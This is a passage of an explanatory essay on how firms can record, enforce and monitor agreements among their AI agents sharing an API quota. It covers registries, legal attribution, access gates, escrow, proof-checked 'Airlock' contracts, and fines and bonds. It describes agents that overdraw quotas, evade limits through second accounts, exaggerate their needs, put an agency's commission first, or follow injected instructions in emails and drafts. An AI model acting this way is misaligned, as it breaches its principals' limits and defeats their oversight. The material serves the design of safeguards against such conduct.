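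Teams that used the mechanism scored up to 18.7 points higher on tasks than teams that used other coordination methods. However, those agents all shared one mission, so the gain is evidence that clear records help agents coordinate. It doesn't show that records restrain an agent that would profit from a breach.

The version number prevents parties from signing different drafts, which is an easy mistake when several are negotiating. Without it, three firms could sign a quota of 1,000 while the fourth signs an earlier draft with 1,100, and the registry would hold four signatures even though the firms had not agreed on a quota.

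The firms' entry might look like this. The charge and the bond are in the same units as the payoffs.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Pool agreement 7, version 1 |
| Parties | Firms A, B, C and D, each with its legal name and company number |
| Agents | One per firm, identified by its public key. The firm is also bound by the acts of any replacement on the same account |
| Authority | For each firm, a mandate signed by a named officer that sets out what the agent may agree to |
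| Resource | The joint account, with 4,000 API calls a day |
| Quota | 1,000 calls per firm, from midnight to midnight UTC |
| Evidence | The provider's signed usage report, due at 06:00 the next day. Firms may object until noon |
| Charge | 6 for each day on which a firm exceeds its quota, with 2 going to each other firm by 18:00 the next day |
| Bond | 12 per firm, held by the provider |
| Start | 1 March, if the registry holds all four signatures and bonds by then. Otherwise the agreement is void |
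| Expiry | The end of 31 May. The provider returns the bonds once the firms have settled the last day |
| Withdrawal | Seven days' notice, after which the agreement ends for everyone |
| Release | Each firm may waive only what others owe to it, by a signed entry |
| Amendment | A new version signed by all four firms |
| Disputes | A named arbitrator and a governing law |
| Signatures | Four signatures on the full text above, each with its time |

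A *bond* is a deposit that a firm makes in advance and loses if the others establish a breach. Here it covers two charges, because Firm C could overdraw again on Tuesday before Monday's charge fell due.

The recorded times prevent disputes about the order of events. If Firm A sends a notice of withdrawal one minute before midnight and Firm B receives it two minutes later, the firms may disagree about when the seven-day notice period began. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance to count from the time the registry records the notice.

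### One day kept and one day broken

All 12 quota commitments become active at 00:00 on 2 March. Firm B's agent makes 940 calls, and the others also stay within their limits. By the end of the day the firms have kept their commitments, but the registry doesn't show this until the usage report arrives at 06:00 on 3 March. Nobody objects by noon, and the registry marks the day as fulfilled. No payment commitment ever became active, and each firm has its 10.

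On 3 March, Firm C's agent makes 1,380 calls. It violates its quota commitments with the 1,001st, perhaps in mid-afternoon, but again the other firms don't see the evidence until the next morning. The registry then marks Firm C's quota commitments to them as violated and its three payment commitments as active. Firm C doesn't object, and by 18:00 it has paid 2 to each of the others. Firm C ends with 14 − 6 = 8 for the day, and the others have 8 + 2 = 10.

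The payment commitments are now fulfilled, but the quota commitments remain violated. The registry records both Firm C's overdraft and its payment. A firm deciding whether to renew in June may view a firm that overdraws but always pays very differently from one that overdraws and doesn't always pay. If Firm C had not paid, the registry would show three more violations, and the other firms would have to seek payment from the bond.

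### Signatures, hashes and who keeps the log

A *digital signature* links a text to a key. Each firm's agent holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, and changing a single character makes the check fail. The signature doesn't show that the signer understood the text or had permission to sign it.

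A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A program can make a log *append-only*, so that users can add entries but not alter old ones, by including in each new entry the hash of the one before. Altering an old entry then changes every later hash.

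Hash chaining protects the log only if someone other than the operator has a record of the earlier hashes. An operator with the sole copy could alter an entry and recompute every later hash in seconds. It could also show Firm A one version and Firm B another. The firms can catch both tricks if each receives the latest hash every day and they compare them.

Reid and colleagues describe systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations govern the agents under agreed rules, and open environments where agents meet with no central authority. Registry designs vary in a similar way.

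| | One operator's log | A log shared by the four firms | A public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The operator can rewrite entries unless others keep the hashes | One dishonest firm can't rewrite entries | Rewriting requires control over a large part of the network |
| Privacy | The operator and the firms can read everything | Only the firms can read entries | Anyone can read what the firms publish, permanently |
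| Outages | The log stops if the operator does | The log continues if one firm is offline | The log survives the loss of any firm, though fees or congestion may delay entries |
| Suits | Firms that already trust a common provider | A few known firms with no trusted operator | Strangers, or many parties that come and go |

The four firms could run the shared log by accepting a status change once three of them have signed it. Any two groups of three have at least two members in common. If only one firm is dishonest, two contradictory entries could be accepted only if an honest firm signed both, which it would refuse to do. The log also keeps working with one firm offline. Two dishonest firms could defeat it by signing one version with Firm C and a contradictory version with Firm D.

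With a blockchain, the firms would not have to trust each other about the record, but they would still have to trust the provider's meter, which supplies the only fact that matters each day. A blockchain would also expose the firms' dealings. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* criticises one blockchain registry for creating a permanent public graph of which agents have interacted. The firms could keep the text of their entry private and publish only its hash. They should add a random string to the text before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider who knew the template could try every plausible quota until the hash matched. At least one of the four firms would also have to keep the text, because it can't be recovered from the hash.

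The best choice for these firms is probably a log kept by the provider, which sends each firm a signed copy of the entry and the latest hash every day. The provider already controls the meter and the account, so a more elaborate log would protect the firms against only a small part of what the provider could do to them.

### Agent registries in use

The best-known public registry for AI agents follows the third design. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed it in August 2025 as a standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. The standard was still a draft in September 2026, although its contracts had been running on Ethereum's main network since January, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy.

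Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specifies three registries:

- *Identity.* Each agent gets a numbered token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a file, usually stored elsewhere, with the agent's name, its description and the addresses of its services.
- *Reputation.* Clients post scores, with optional tags and a link to a longer report. The registry keeps a hash of the report, so that readers can tell if someone has changed it. A client can mark its own feedback as revoked but can't erase it.
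- *Validation.* An agent asks a named validator to check a piece of work, and the validator answers with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the task or verify a cryptographic proof. The standard leaves any penalty for false validation to other systems.

Only the first two registries are in official use. Uttam Singh reports that the developers withdrew the validation registry for further work, which leaves the standard without the part that would check whether agents did what they claimed. The deployed reputation registry is also looser than its specification, which limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The deployed version accepts almost any number from anyone except the agent's owner and operators.

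For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation event on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
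| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of registered identities never had a file, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Registration counts also don't track use across networks. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks, with about ten feedback records per identity on Base and one for every twenty identities on BNB Smart Chain.

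The scores are easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent in the data of Xiong and colleagues had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one new record of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A careful reader can filter out such values, and the specification includes a warning against unfiltered averages. But even with scores capped at 100, one more top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score above 90. On Base, that rating cost about 1/259 of the median amount that agents had received in payments.

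The finding of coordination is less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded from the same source, but this method could also link unrelated customers of one exchange. However, the largest groups also reused the same scores and tags across many agents, which suggests automation. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction with each review and limiting each principal's influence, since one principal can control many addresses.

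A bigger problem for the four firms is that ERC-8004 has no fields for recording an agreement's debtor, creditor, terms or current status. It only describes agents and what others think of them. The firms could use its tokens to identify their agents, but a token is a poor substitute for a company's name. Uttam Singh points out that an owner can sell a token along with its reputation. The holder also may not operate the agent. Xiong and colleagues found one platform account that had received 6,975 tokens and passed on 6,909 of them.

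*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its service address, its model or software version, its wallet's authority, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. The operator and the permitted tasks matter most for an agreement, because they determine whom the other parties can hold to it.

### When an agent's signature binds its firm

An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing that a court could seize. If Firm C's agent signs the entry, the agreement is worth little unless Firm C has to honour it.

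American law has addressed simpler versions of this problem for over 25 years. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or saw the resulting terms. The federal *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000) also stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

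Under the state act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. A signature from a key that Firm C had registered for its agent would be strong evidence that the record was Firm C's act.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), goes further. It lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have none, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but the four firms can write the same rule into their contract. Their entry could state that any signature made with a firm's listed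 key, and within its published mandate, is that firm's act.

The *mandate* is a separate document in which the firm states what its agent may agree to. Firm C's might allow quotas of at least 900 calls and charges of up to 10 a day, until the end of May. Payment companies have begun to use something similar. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign mandates that record what an agent may buy, so that merchants and payment providers can check the agent's authority.

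Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a registrar for whole economies of agents. It links every agent to a principal, and a chain of ownership leads from each agent to a human who bears the rewards and sanctions. The design comes from a blockchain foundation, and the registrar is an agent that the participants have to trust from the start. If it linked an agent to the wrong person, every later signature by that agent would be attached to that person too. For four known firms, it is cheaper and probably safer to check each company number and telephone the officer who signed the mandate.

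### Mistaken and unauthorised consent

Suppose Firm C's agent signs a charge of 60 when its mandate allows 10. If the mandate is in the registry, the software can reject the signature before anyone relies on it. If the limit appears only in the agent's private instructions, the other firms cannot know about it. Courts often hold a company to what it led others to believe a human employee had authority to do. Firm C could face a similar argument about its agent, so a firm that wants its limits to count should publish them.

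An agent can also make a mistake within its limits. Under the UNCITRAL model law, the other side can't rely on an automated action if the party it is attributed to could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known that. Suppose a firm without a published limit has an agent that offers to pay 6,000 per overdraft while everyone else is discussing 6. The others should recognise the error, so they could not hold the firm to the offer. If the agent instead accepts a quota of 950 when its firm wanted 1,000, nobody outside the firm has any reason to notice, so the agreement stands.

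American rules on mistakes are less helpful here. The state act lets an individual undo certain errors made when dealing with someone else's program, if the program offered no chance to correct them. That rule doesn't cover two programs dealing with each other, but another provision does. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. The firms could therefore agree that each agent must repeat the main terms back, in a fixed format, before it signs.

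Courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades in which a program had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, after a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. Because the program was deterministic, the majority looked at what its programmer had known or believed, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held the exchange liable for the reversal. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody chose its reply to a particular offer in advance. The firms' logs of what their agents read and wrote might then become important evidence.

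The hardest cases are those in which someone steals an agent's key, or another party hides instructions in a draft that lead the agent to sign it. If every signature from a listed key binds the firm, the firm bears the resulting loss until it reports the problem. The registry should let a firm revoke a key at once and should show the time of revocation, so that everyone can tell which signatures came later. If a new agreement takes effect a day after the last signature and each firm's officer receives a copy immediately, the officer also has a chance to object.

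The four firms can avoid most of these problems by having a person at each firm sign the entry. Each signature covers three months, so having agents sign instead would save little time. The agents can still object to usage reports and sign waivers, where a mistake on any one day loses a few units at most.

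## Preventing breaches before they happen

Firm C paid the charge for its 1,380 calls on 3 March, but nothing had stopped its agent from exceeding the limit of 1,000. The provider could have prevented this by refusing all further calls from Firm C once it reached the limit.

One way to prevent a breach is to make the forbidden action impossible, as the "hard" devices of Dafoe and colleagues do. Researchers who study norms for software agents call this form of prevention *regimentation*. The usual alternative is a *penalty*, a loss that an agent suffers after someone detects its breach.

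A penalty deters only an agent that takes it into account. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that legal obligations would not by themselves make an agent care about breaking them, and that compensation cannot undo every harm. An agent may also misread its instructions or follow malicious ones hidden in a web page. A gate that enforces a limit of 1,000 calls by refusing the next one works in all these cases.

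A breach can be prevented only if someone controls what the agent would need to commit it. An access limit controls one resource. Escrow and smart contracts control any assets the parties hand over. The proofs that Ciliberto and colleagues propose cover everything an agent does through an agreed set of tools, but they are also the most demanding of these methods.

### Limits at the point of access

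The simplest gate is a counter. The provider's software looks up how many calls a firm has made since midnight, adds one, and forwards the call only if the new total is at most 1,000. The software has to count each call before forwarding it. Suppose Firm C has made 990 calls and sends 50 more at once. A gate that updates its count only when replies come back may forward all 50, while one that counts first will forward only 10.

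*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets out a fuller scheme, in which a contract states what an agent may use as well as what it should produce. The contract can limit calls, rounds of work, running time, money and *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language model providers usually charge for. Ye and Tan cite a four-agent research system that had no budget or stopping condition. Two of its agents got stuck in a loop of clarifications for eleven days and ran up an API bill of $47,000.

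Ye and Tan describe their enforcement as regimented, but how much it prevents depends on the resource. Software can count API calls before they happen, but it can count the tokens a call uses only after the call has ended. It therefore can't stop a single large call from exceeding the budget, only the calls that follow. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. Firms that shared a token budget would therefore need to cap the length of each reply and keep some tokens in reserve.

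A limit also has to survive delegation. Suppose Firm A's agent starts two helpers and each gets its own limit of 1,000 calls. Together the three could make 3,000 calls without any of them exceeding a limit. Ye and Tan rule this out by requiring that the budgets an agent hands on add up to no more than its own. If the agent has a budget *B* and gives its *k* helpers budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, then

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B*

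With a quota of 1,000 calls, Firm A's agent could give two helpers 400 each and keep 200 for itself. The same rule applies to the helpers, so a helper with 400 calls can pass on at most 400.

Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10% to 15% of a shared budget for unexpected needs, and returning whatever an agent leaves unused. If the four firms held back 10% of their 4,000 calls, each would have a quota of 900. A firm that finished its day's work after 840 calls would return 60, and the reserve would rise from 400 to 460.

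In a test on 50 research topics, a three-agent system never handed out more than its total budget. This shows that the software works, but the result is hardly surprising because the software checks every allocation in advance. Another test was more informative about how limits affect performance. A pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems, once with at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limited agents, which also saw how much of their budget remained, used 90% fewer tokens on average but solved 52.9% of the problems, down from 60.0%. The drop was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size.

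A firm might evade its quota by using a second login or a separate account. If the provider counts calls separately for each login to the joint account, Firm A could register another login in a subsidiary's name and gain a second quota. The rule on delegated budgets blocks this if the provider applies it whenever it issues a login, because the four existing quotas already use up all 4,000 calls. An account outside the joint one is harder to deal with, because its calls don't count toward Firm A's quota but still slow everyone down if they compete for the same servers. To prevent this, the provider would have to know that the outside account belongs to Firm A.

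A firm can also misstate its need before the gate starts running. Suppose every firm needs 1,000 calls and the provider divides the pool in proportion to what each asks for. If Firm A asks for 2,000 and the others ask honestly, Firm A gets 1,600 and the others get 800 each. The gate then enforces this division. Ye and Tan suggest capping what agents can claim, which limits the exaggeration. Equal quotas remove the incentive to exaggerate but ignore real differences between the firms.

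### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow prevents breaches by putting the asset at stake beyond either party's control. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes one agent hiring another to perform a computation. The client deposits the payment in a smart contract. When the contractor finishes, it submits a cryptographic proof of the work, and the smart contract checks the proof and releases the money. The contractor therefore gets paid only if it finishes, and the client can't withhold payment once the work is proven finished.

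A smart contract controls only what it holds. If the four firms each deposit money with it, it can guarantee that a firm whose agent overdraws pays the charge of 6, but it can't stop the agent from overdrawing. To do that, the contract would have to control access. It could issue each firm 1,000 vouchers at midnight, and the provider could refuse any call without one. Since the provider would be the one refusing calls, this arrangement is really an access limit with a public record of vouchers.

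The contract relies on reports for everything outside its custody, and Chan and colleagues saw this as the main obstacle. Blockchain developers call a service that supplies outside facts an *oracle*. Xu proposes using oracles to meter the electricity agents buy. A signature can show that a report came from the provider but, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, not that it is true. If the meter overcounts and puts Firm B above its quota, the smart contract still takes 6 from Firm B.

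Firm B can't prove that it didn't make a call, so it has no equivalent of Xu's proof of completion. The firms would still need their objection period and arbitrator, and the arbitrator would have to do much of the work instead of the program.

Smart contracts can also make it easier to open second accounts. Xu counts it as an advantage that anyone can generate a key pair and begin trading at once, without approval from a bank or government. But if a firm can have as many keys as it likes, a limit on each key does little to restrict the firm.

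The people who operate a blockchain also have their own interests. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how operators exploit their position. The operator that assembles the next batch of transactions, known as a miner or block producer, can see what others have submitted and choose the order. It can then profit at someone else's expense by inserting its own transaction just before or after theirs. Blockchain researchers call this *maximal extractable value*.

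Suppose the four firms can trade vouchers. Firm A has a deadline and offers up to 9 for Firm B's spare vouchers, which Firm B would sell for 2. The operator sees both offers, buys the vouchers for 2 and resells them for almost 9. The operator has taken nearly all the gain from the trade, although nobody has broken the agreement. An operator could also delay Firm C's payment until after 18:00, which would put Firm C in breach.

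Sun and colleagues reply that a single trusted operator may be no safer, citing antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions. They expect cryptography to help. For instance, the firms could submit sealed offers and open them only after the operator had fixed their order, which would give the operator much less to exploit. The researchers concede that applying such methods to AI agents still needs much more research. Several of them work for organisations with a stake in blockchains, including the Ethereum Foundation and the investment firm Pantera Capital.

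*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses another possible defence, *trusted hardware*. This is a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner and can certify which program it is running. It isn't immune to attack either, since researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by, for example, measuring the timing of its memory cache.

The provider is probably the operator that the four firms have most reason to watch. If it earns money on every call, it may be willing to sell Firm A more than its quota, much as the third party in Schelling's house sale might accept payment to release the buyer. The firms could make the provider a party to the agreement and reserve the right to inspect its logs.

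### A proof for every action

The scheme that Ciliberto and colleagues published in October 2026 goes further than a counter or a deposit. The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the *Airlock*, and can act on the outside world only through the tools listed in its contract. With each tool call it submits a mathematical proof that the call will keep to the contract, and a small program checks the proof. The Airlock makes the call only if the proof is valid. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try something else. Finding a proof can be hard, but the untrusted agent does that work, and checking the proof is easy.

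In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and it may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model, with a prompt that both sides agreed when they signed. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. An invented session shows what happens when the agent puts the agency's interests first and then falls for a fraudulent email:

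| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | The Airlock refuses, because the hotel has no rating |
| Ask for a rating of the Belvedere, twice | It gets a 5, then the same recorded 5 |
| Ask for a rating of Hotel Aurora, then book it for 900 euros | The hotel gets an 8, and the booking goes through |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | The Airlock refuses, because the address isn't the consulate's |
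| Claim the fee before the visa arrives | The Airlock refuses |
| Claim the fee with all three nights booked and the visa granted | The Airlock pays the agency 300 euros without asking the family |

The Airlock blocks these calls because the agent can't prove a false statement, such as that the Belvedere has a rating of at least 7. It doesn't have to detect the commission or the fraud.

The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let *s* be the state of affairs before the call. Write *D*(*s*, *s*′) if the call could lead to the state *s*′, either at the end or along the way, and *C*(*s*′) if all the clauses hold in that state. The agent often can't see everything, so it has to consider every *s* that fits what it sees and in which the clauses hold. For each one, it must prove:

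for every *s*′, if *D*(*s*, *s*′) then *C*(*s*′)

It must also prove that the tool's description covers the call. Otherwise a call with no described outcomes would pass automatically.

In the pool, the state is the number of calls *n* that Firm A has made today. A call either fails and leaves *n* unchanged or raises it to *n* + 1, so the agent has to prove that *n* + 1 ≤ 1,000. It can do so after 999 calls but not after 1,000. If a tool automatically retries a failed call up to twice, one request may use three calls. The agent then has to prove that *n* + 3 ≤ 1,000, so it can't use that tool once *n* reaches 998.

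For a plain quota, the proofs achieve no more than a counter would. They are more useful when a clause is hard to turn into rules about individual actions. For instance, the travel budget needs no limit per booking. The agent can spend 900 euros on one night and 300 on the next, as long as it proves that each new commitment fits within the total.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The agency can't collect its fee unless the agent has proved that the job is done. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. None of this guarantees that the job gets done, because an agent that finds no valid proofs can do nothing.

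The guarantees don't require anyone to trust the agent, but they do require several other things:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs the software that the parties agreed on. The parties check the software through trusted hardware, so the weaknesses that Schlegel and Sun describe matter here too.
- The description of each tool includes everything that could happen. If a payment company sometimes charges slightly more than the stated limit, the description has to allow for it.
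- The records match the world. A genuine booking confirmation is no help if the hotel gives the room to someone else.
- The clauses say what the parties meant.
- The agent has no other way to act on whatever the contract protects.

A second account violates the last condition. If Firm A runs one agent inside the Airlock and another outside it with a separate login, the firm still overdraws even though every proof is valid. To prevent this, the Airlock would have to hold Firm A's only login.

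A badly written clause can make an agreement fail even if everything else works. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. The pool's quota has a similar gap because it runs from midnight to midnight. An agent can make 1,000 calls just before midnight and another 1,000 just after, which keeps to the quota on both days but may stall the service. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search for such cases before the parties sign, but they haven't tested this yet.

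Proofs don't show whether an agent has misstated its need either. Suppose a clause allows a firm 1,200 calls on a day when its work is urgent, and a language model judges the urgency. An agent that exaggerates how urgent its deadline is may get a favourable verdict, and it can then give a valid proof that the model reached that verdict. Ciliberto and colleagues raise the same concern about hotel descriptions written to win a good rating.

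The paper covers one agent under one contract and leaves several agents with shared resources to a second paper, which is a serious gap for the four firms. Suppose they replace their quotas with a single clause that keeps total use at or below 4,000 calls. Before each call, Firm A's agent would have to prove that the clause will hold however many calls the other three might make in the meantime. If nothing limits the others, no such proof exists, so the agent can't make any calls. If each of the others has a limit of 1,000, Firm A's agent can safely make 1,000 calls, the same number its quota allowed. To use the others' spare capacity, it would need a guarantee that they won't claim it back.

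Ciliberto and colleagues checked their mathematics in Lean 4, the software that Duclaux and colleagues used for their program games. They leave it to later work to measure how often real agents would find the proofs in time and at what cost.

### When a breach is worth allowing

A hard limit stops overdrafts that do more good than harm, whereas a charge equal to the harm allows them, as the payment contract showed. Suppose Firm A faces a deadline one day and would gain 9 from extra calls instead of the usual 4.

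| | Firm A | Each other firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at the quota | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Overdraft with no charge | 19 | 8 | 43 |
| Overdraft with a charge of 6 | 13 | 10 | 43 |

The cap prevents a net gain of 3. The charge allows that gain and compensates the others. Nobody has to judge whether the deadline is real, because Firm A shows that the calls are worth more than 6 to it by paying 6 for them. Economists and lawyers call this an *efficient breach*.

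Under a hard cap, Firm A could ask the other three firms to lift the limit for a day. If it paid each of them 2.5, it would end with 11.5 and they would each end with 10.5. But it would need all three to agree before the deadline, and any of them could hold out for more.

The case for the charge weakens if the harm varies. Suppose an overdraft sometimes stalls the whole pool and costs the other firms a total of 20. On those days, Firm A would still gain 3 after paying the charge, but the four firms' total would fall to 29. If this happens on a fraction *p* of the days Firm A overdraws, the average harm is 6 + 14*p*, which exceeds the gain of 9 when *p* is above 3/14, or about 21%. The firms' agreement also sets the same charge for an overdraft of any size, so an agent that has decided to pay has little reason to stop at 1,380 calls.

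In practice, the group may not lose much from the cap. If a day like Firm A's comes once a month, the group loses 3 every 30 days, or 0.1 a day. Collecting charges could easily cost more than that.

Prevention is clearly better when the harm is irreversible, because a charge can at best compensate people for the loss. Nobody can recall a passport copy that an agent has sent to a stranger, and a fish stock may never recover if it falls too low.

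Prevention is also better when the agent or its firm can't pay. If Firm A has only 3 left, a charge of 6 collects only 3. Its agent gains 4 by overdrawing, so Firm A ends with 14 − 3 = 11 instead of 10, and the others bear the rest of the loss. Even a solvent firm may gain more from one breach than anyone could collect from it. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to devices that rely on monitoring and penalties, and mention a $20 million loss from such a mismatch. In 2023 they found that most working systems still relied on penalties because the cryptographic alternative was slow. Proving that a neural network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had run correctly added 10 to 20 times the normal running time.

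The four firms can combine a charge with a gate. The provider could refuse the 1,001st call until Firm A has paid 6 to the others, and refuse all calls above 1,400. A firm with an urgent job could buy extra calls, a firm that couldn't pay would stay at its quota, and a runaway agent couldn't empty the pool. But this works only for calls that reach the gate. A firm with an undisclosed second account avoids the payment and the ceiling, so the others still need a way to detect such accounts.

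## Detecting breaches and setting penalties

Other firms can penalise a firm for using an undisclosed second account only if they detect the extra calls, and any monitor makes mistakes. Suppose the provider compares billing details and traffic patterns every night. It has a 0.8 probability of catching a firm that exceeded its quota and a 0.05 probability of wrongly accusing one that didn't, for example because it mistook an outsider's calls for the firm's.

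### How large the charge has to be

Let *g* be the gain from a breach, *F* the charge, *p* the chance that the monitor catches a breach and *q* the chance that it charges a compliant agent by mistake. An agent that overdraws gains *g* and pays *pF* on average. An agent that keeps to its quota gains nothing extra and still pays *qF* on average. Overdrawing is the worse choice if *g* − *pF* is less than −*qF*, which means that

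(*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*

In the pool, 0.75*F* has to exceed 4, so the charge must be above 5.33. The firms' contract sets it at 6, which is slightly more than enough. With that charge, an agent that overdraws loses 0.8 a day on average (4 − 4.8) and a compliant agent loses 0.3, so overdrawing leaves an agent only 0.5 a day worse off than complying.

Mistaken charges weaken deterrence because an agent that may be charged even when it complies has less reason to comply. As detection gets worse, the charge rises slowly at first and then very fast. The error rate is 0.05 throughout the table.

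| Chance of catching an overdraft | The charge must exceed | Average daily cost of mistaken charges to a compliant firm, at that charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 8.89 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | No charge works | – |

Raising the chance of detection from 0.10 to 0.20 would cut the necessary charge from 80 to about 27. Keeping the higher charge would save on monitoring, but a firm may not have 80 to pay, and on any given day a firm that kept the agreement would have a one-in-twenty chance of owing that much.

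The firms set the charge at 6 to equal the harm from an overdraft. Because the monitor is imperfect, however, overdrawing raises a firm's average charge by only 4.5. A firm that would gain 5 from extra calls would therefore overdraw, although the others would lose 6. To make the average increase equal the harm, the firms would have to raise the charge to 8, since 0.75 × 8 = 6.

### Burning fines or sharing them out

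The firms also have to decide what happens to the fines. Suppose all four keep to their quotas and each pays an average of 0.3 a day in mistaken fines. If the provider keeps or destroys the fines, the group's total falls from 40 to 38.8. If the contract gives 2 from each fine to each of the other three firms, every firm also receives an average of 0.3 a day, and the total stays at 40.

Burning the charges can make an agreement worthless. The agreement raises each firm's payoff from 8 to 10, so it is worth having only if errors cost a firm less than 2 a day. The smallest charge that deters overdrawing costs a compliant firm 4*q*/(*p* − *q*) a day, which is below 2 only if *p* is more than three times *q*. Sharing the charges removes this limit on average, though an unlucky firm can still pay much more than it gets back.

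If the firms share the fines, each gains 2 whenever the provider charges one of the others, so it has a reason to supply false evidence. A provider that kept the fines would have a similar reason to invent breaches. Burning the fines removes both incentives, but the firms can probably do better than that by sharing the fines and accepting only evidence that the recipients can't produce themselves, such as the provider's meter readings and billing records.

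### Bonds for agents that can change their names

Penalties deter an agent less if it can escape them by changing its name. Suppose an agent can return under a new name at a cost of 1. The other firms may threaten it with exclusion, a bad record or a debt, but it can escape all of these for 1, so together they deter no more than a loss of 1 would. A bond has to provide the rest of the deterrent. With certain detection and no errors, the bond plus 1 must exceed 4, so the bond must be above 3. With the error rates given above, the total must exceed 5.33, so the bond must be above 4.33.

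The bond of 12 in the firms' registry entry easily meets this test, but it covers only two charges. If the provider takes a week to discover a second account, Firm A could owe seven charges, or 42, by then. The bond therefore must be larger when detection is slow, even if the provider eventually catches every breach.

In markets where agents can easily replace their identities, a good reputation may be a poor safeguard. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its reputation improves. At any time, the agent can steal some of the money clients have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation or a new name. A better reputation gives the agent more future fees to lose, but also more money to steal.

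Which effect is stronger depends on three quantities: the share of the money handled that an honest agent earns as a fee each period (*f*), the share it could steal (*θ*), and the weight it gives to the next period (*β*). If reputation changes very slowly, the fees from honest work are worth *f*/(1 − *β*) per unit of business. If *θ* is larger than that, the temptation to steal grows as the agent's reputation improves. In the numerical examples, the fee is 6% and a thief can take 70%. With *β* at 0.9, the fees are worth 0.6 per unit, less than the 0.7 from theft, so the best-rated agents have the most to gain by cheating. With *β* at 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2, so a better reputation reduces the temptation to steal.

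Gatta and colleagues then add a stake, a bond proportional to the money the agent handles. In one example, with *β* at 0.9, a stake of 30% eliminated every case in which cheating paid. The stake also costs honest agents money, because they could have earned a return on it elsewhere. At the 3% return per period assumed in that example, the loss is 0.9% of the money the agent handles, or 15% of its fee. A larger stake also reduces the effort honest agents put into their work, since additional business becomes less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying agents a return on it. These results come from a mathematical model, without data from real agents.

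The bond costs the four firms very little. At a 10% annual cost of capital, tying up 12 for three months costs a firm about 0.3, while the agreement is worth 2 a day.

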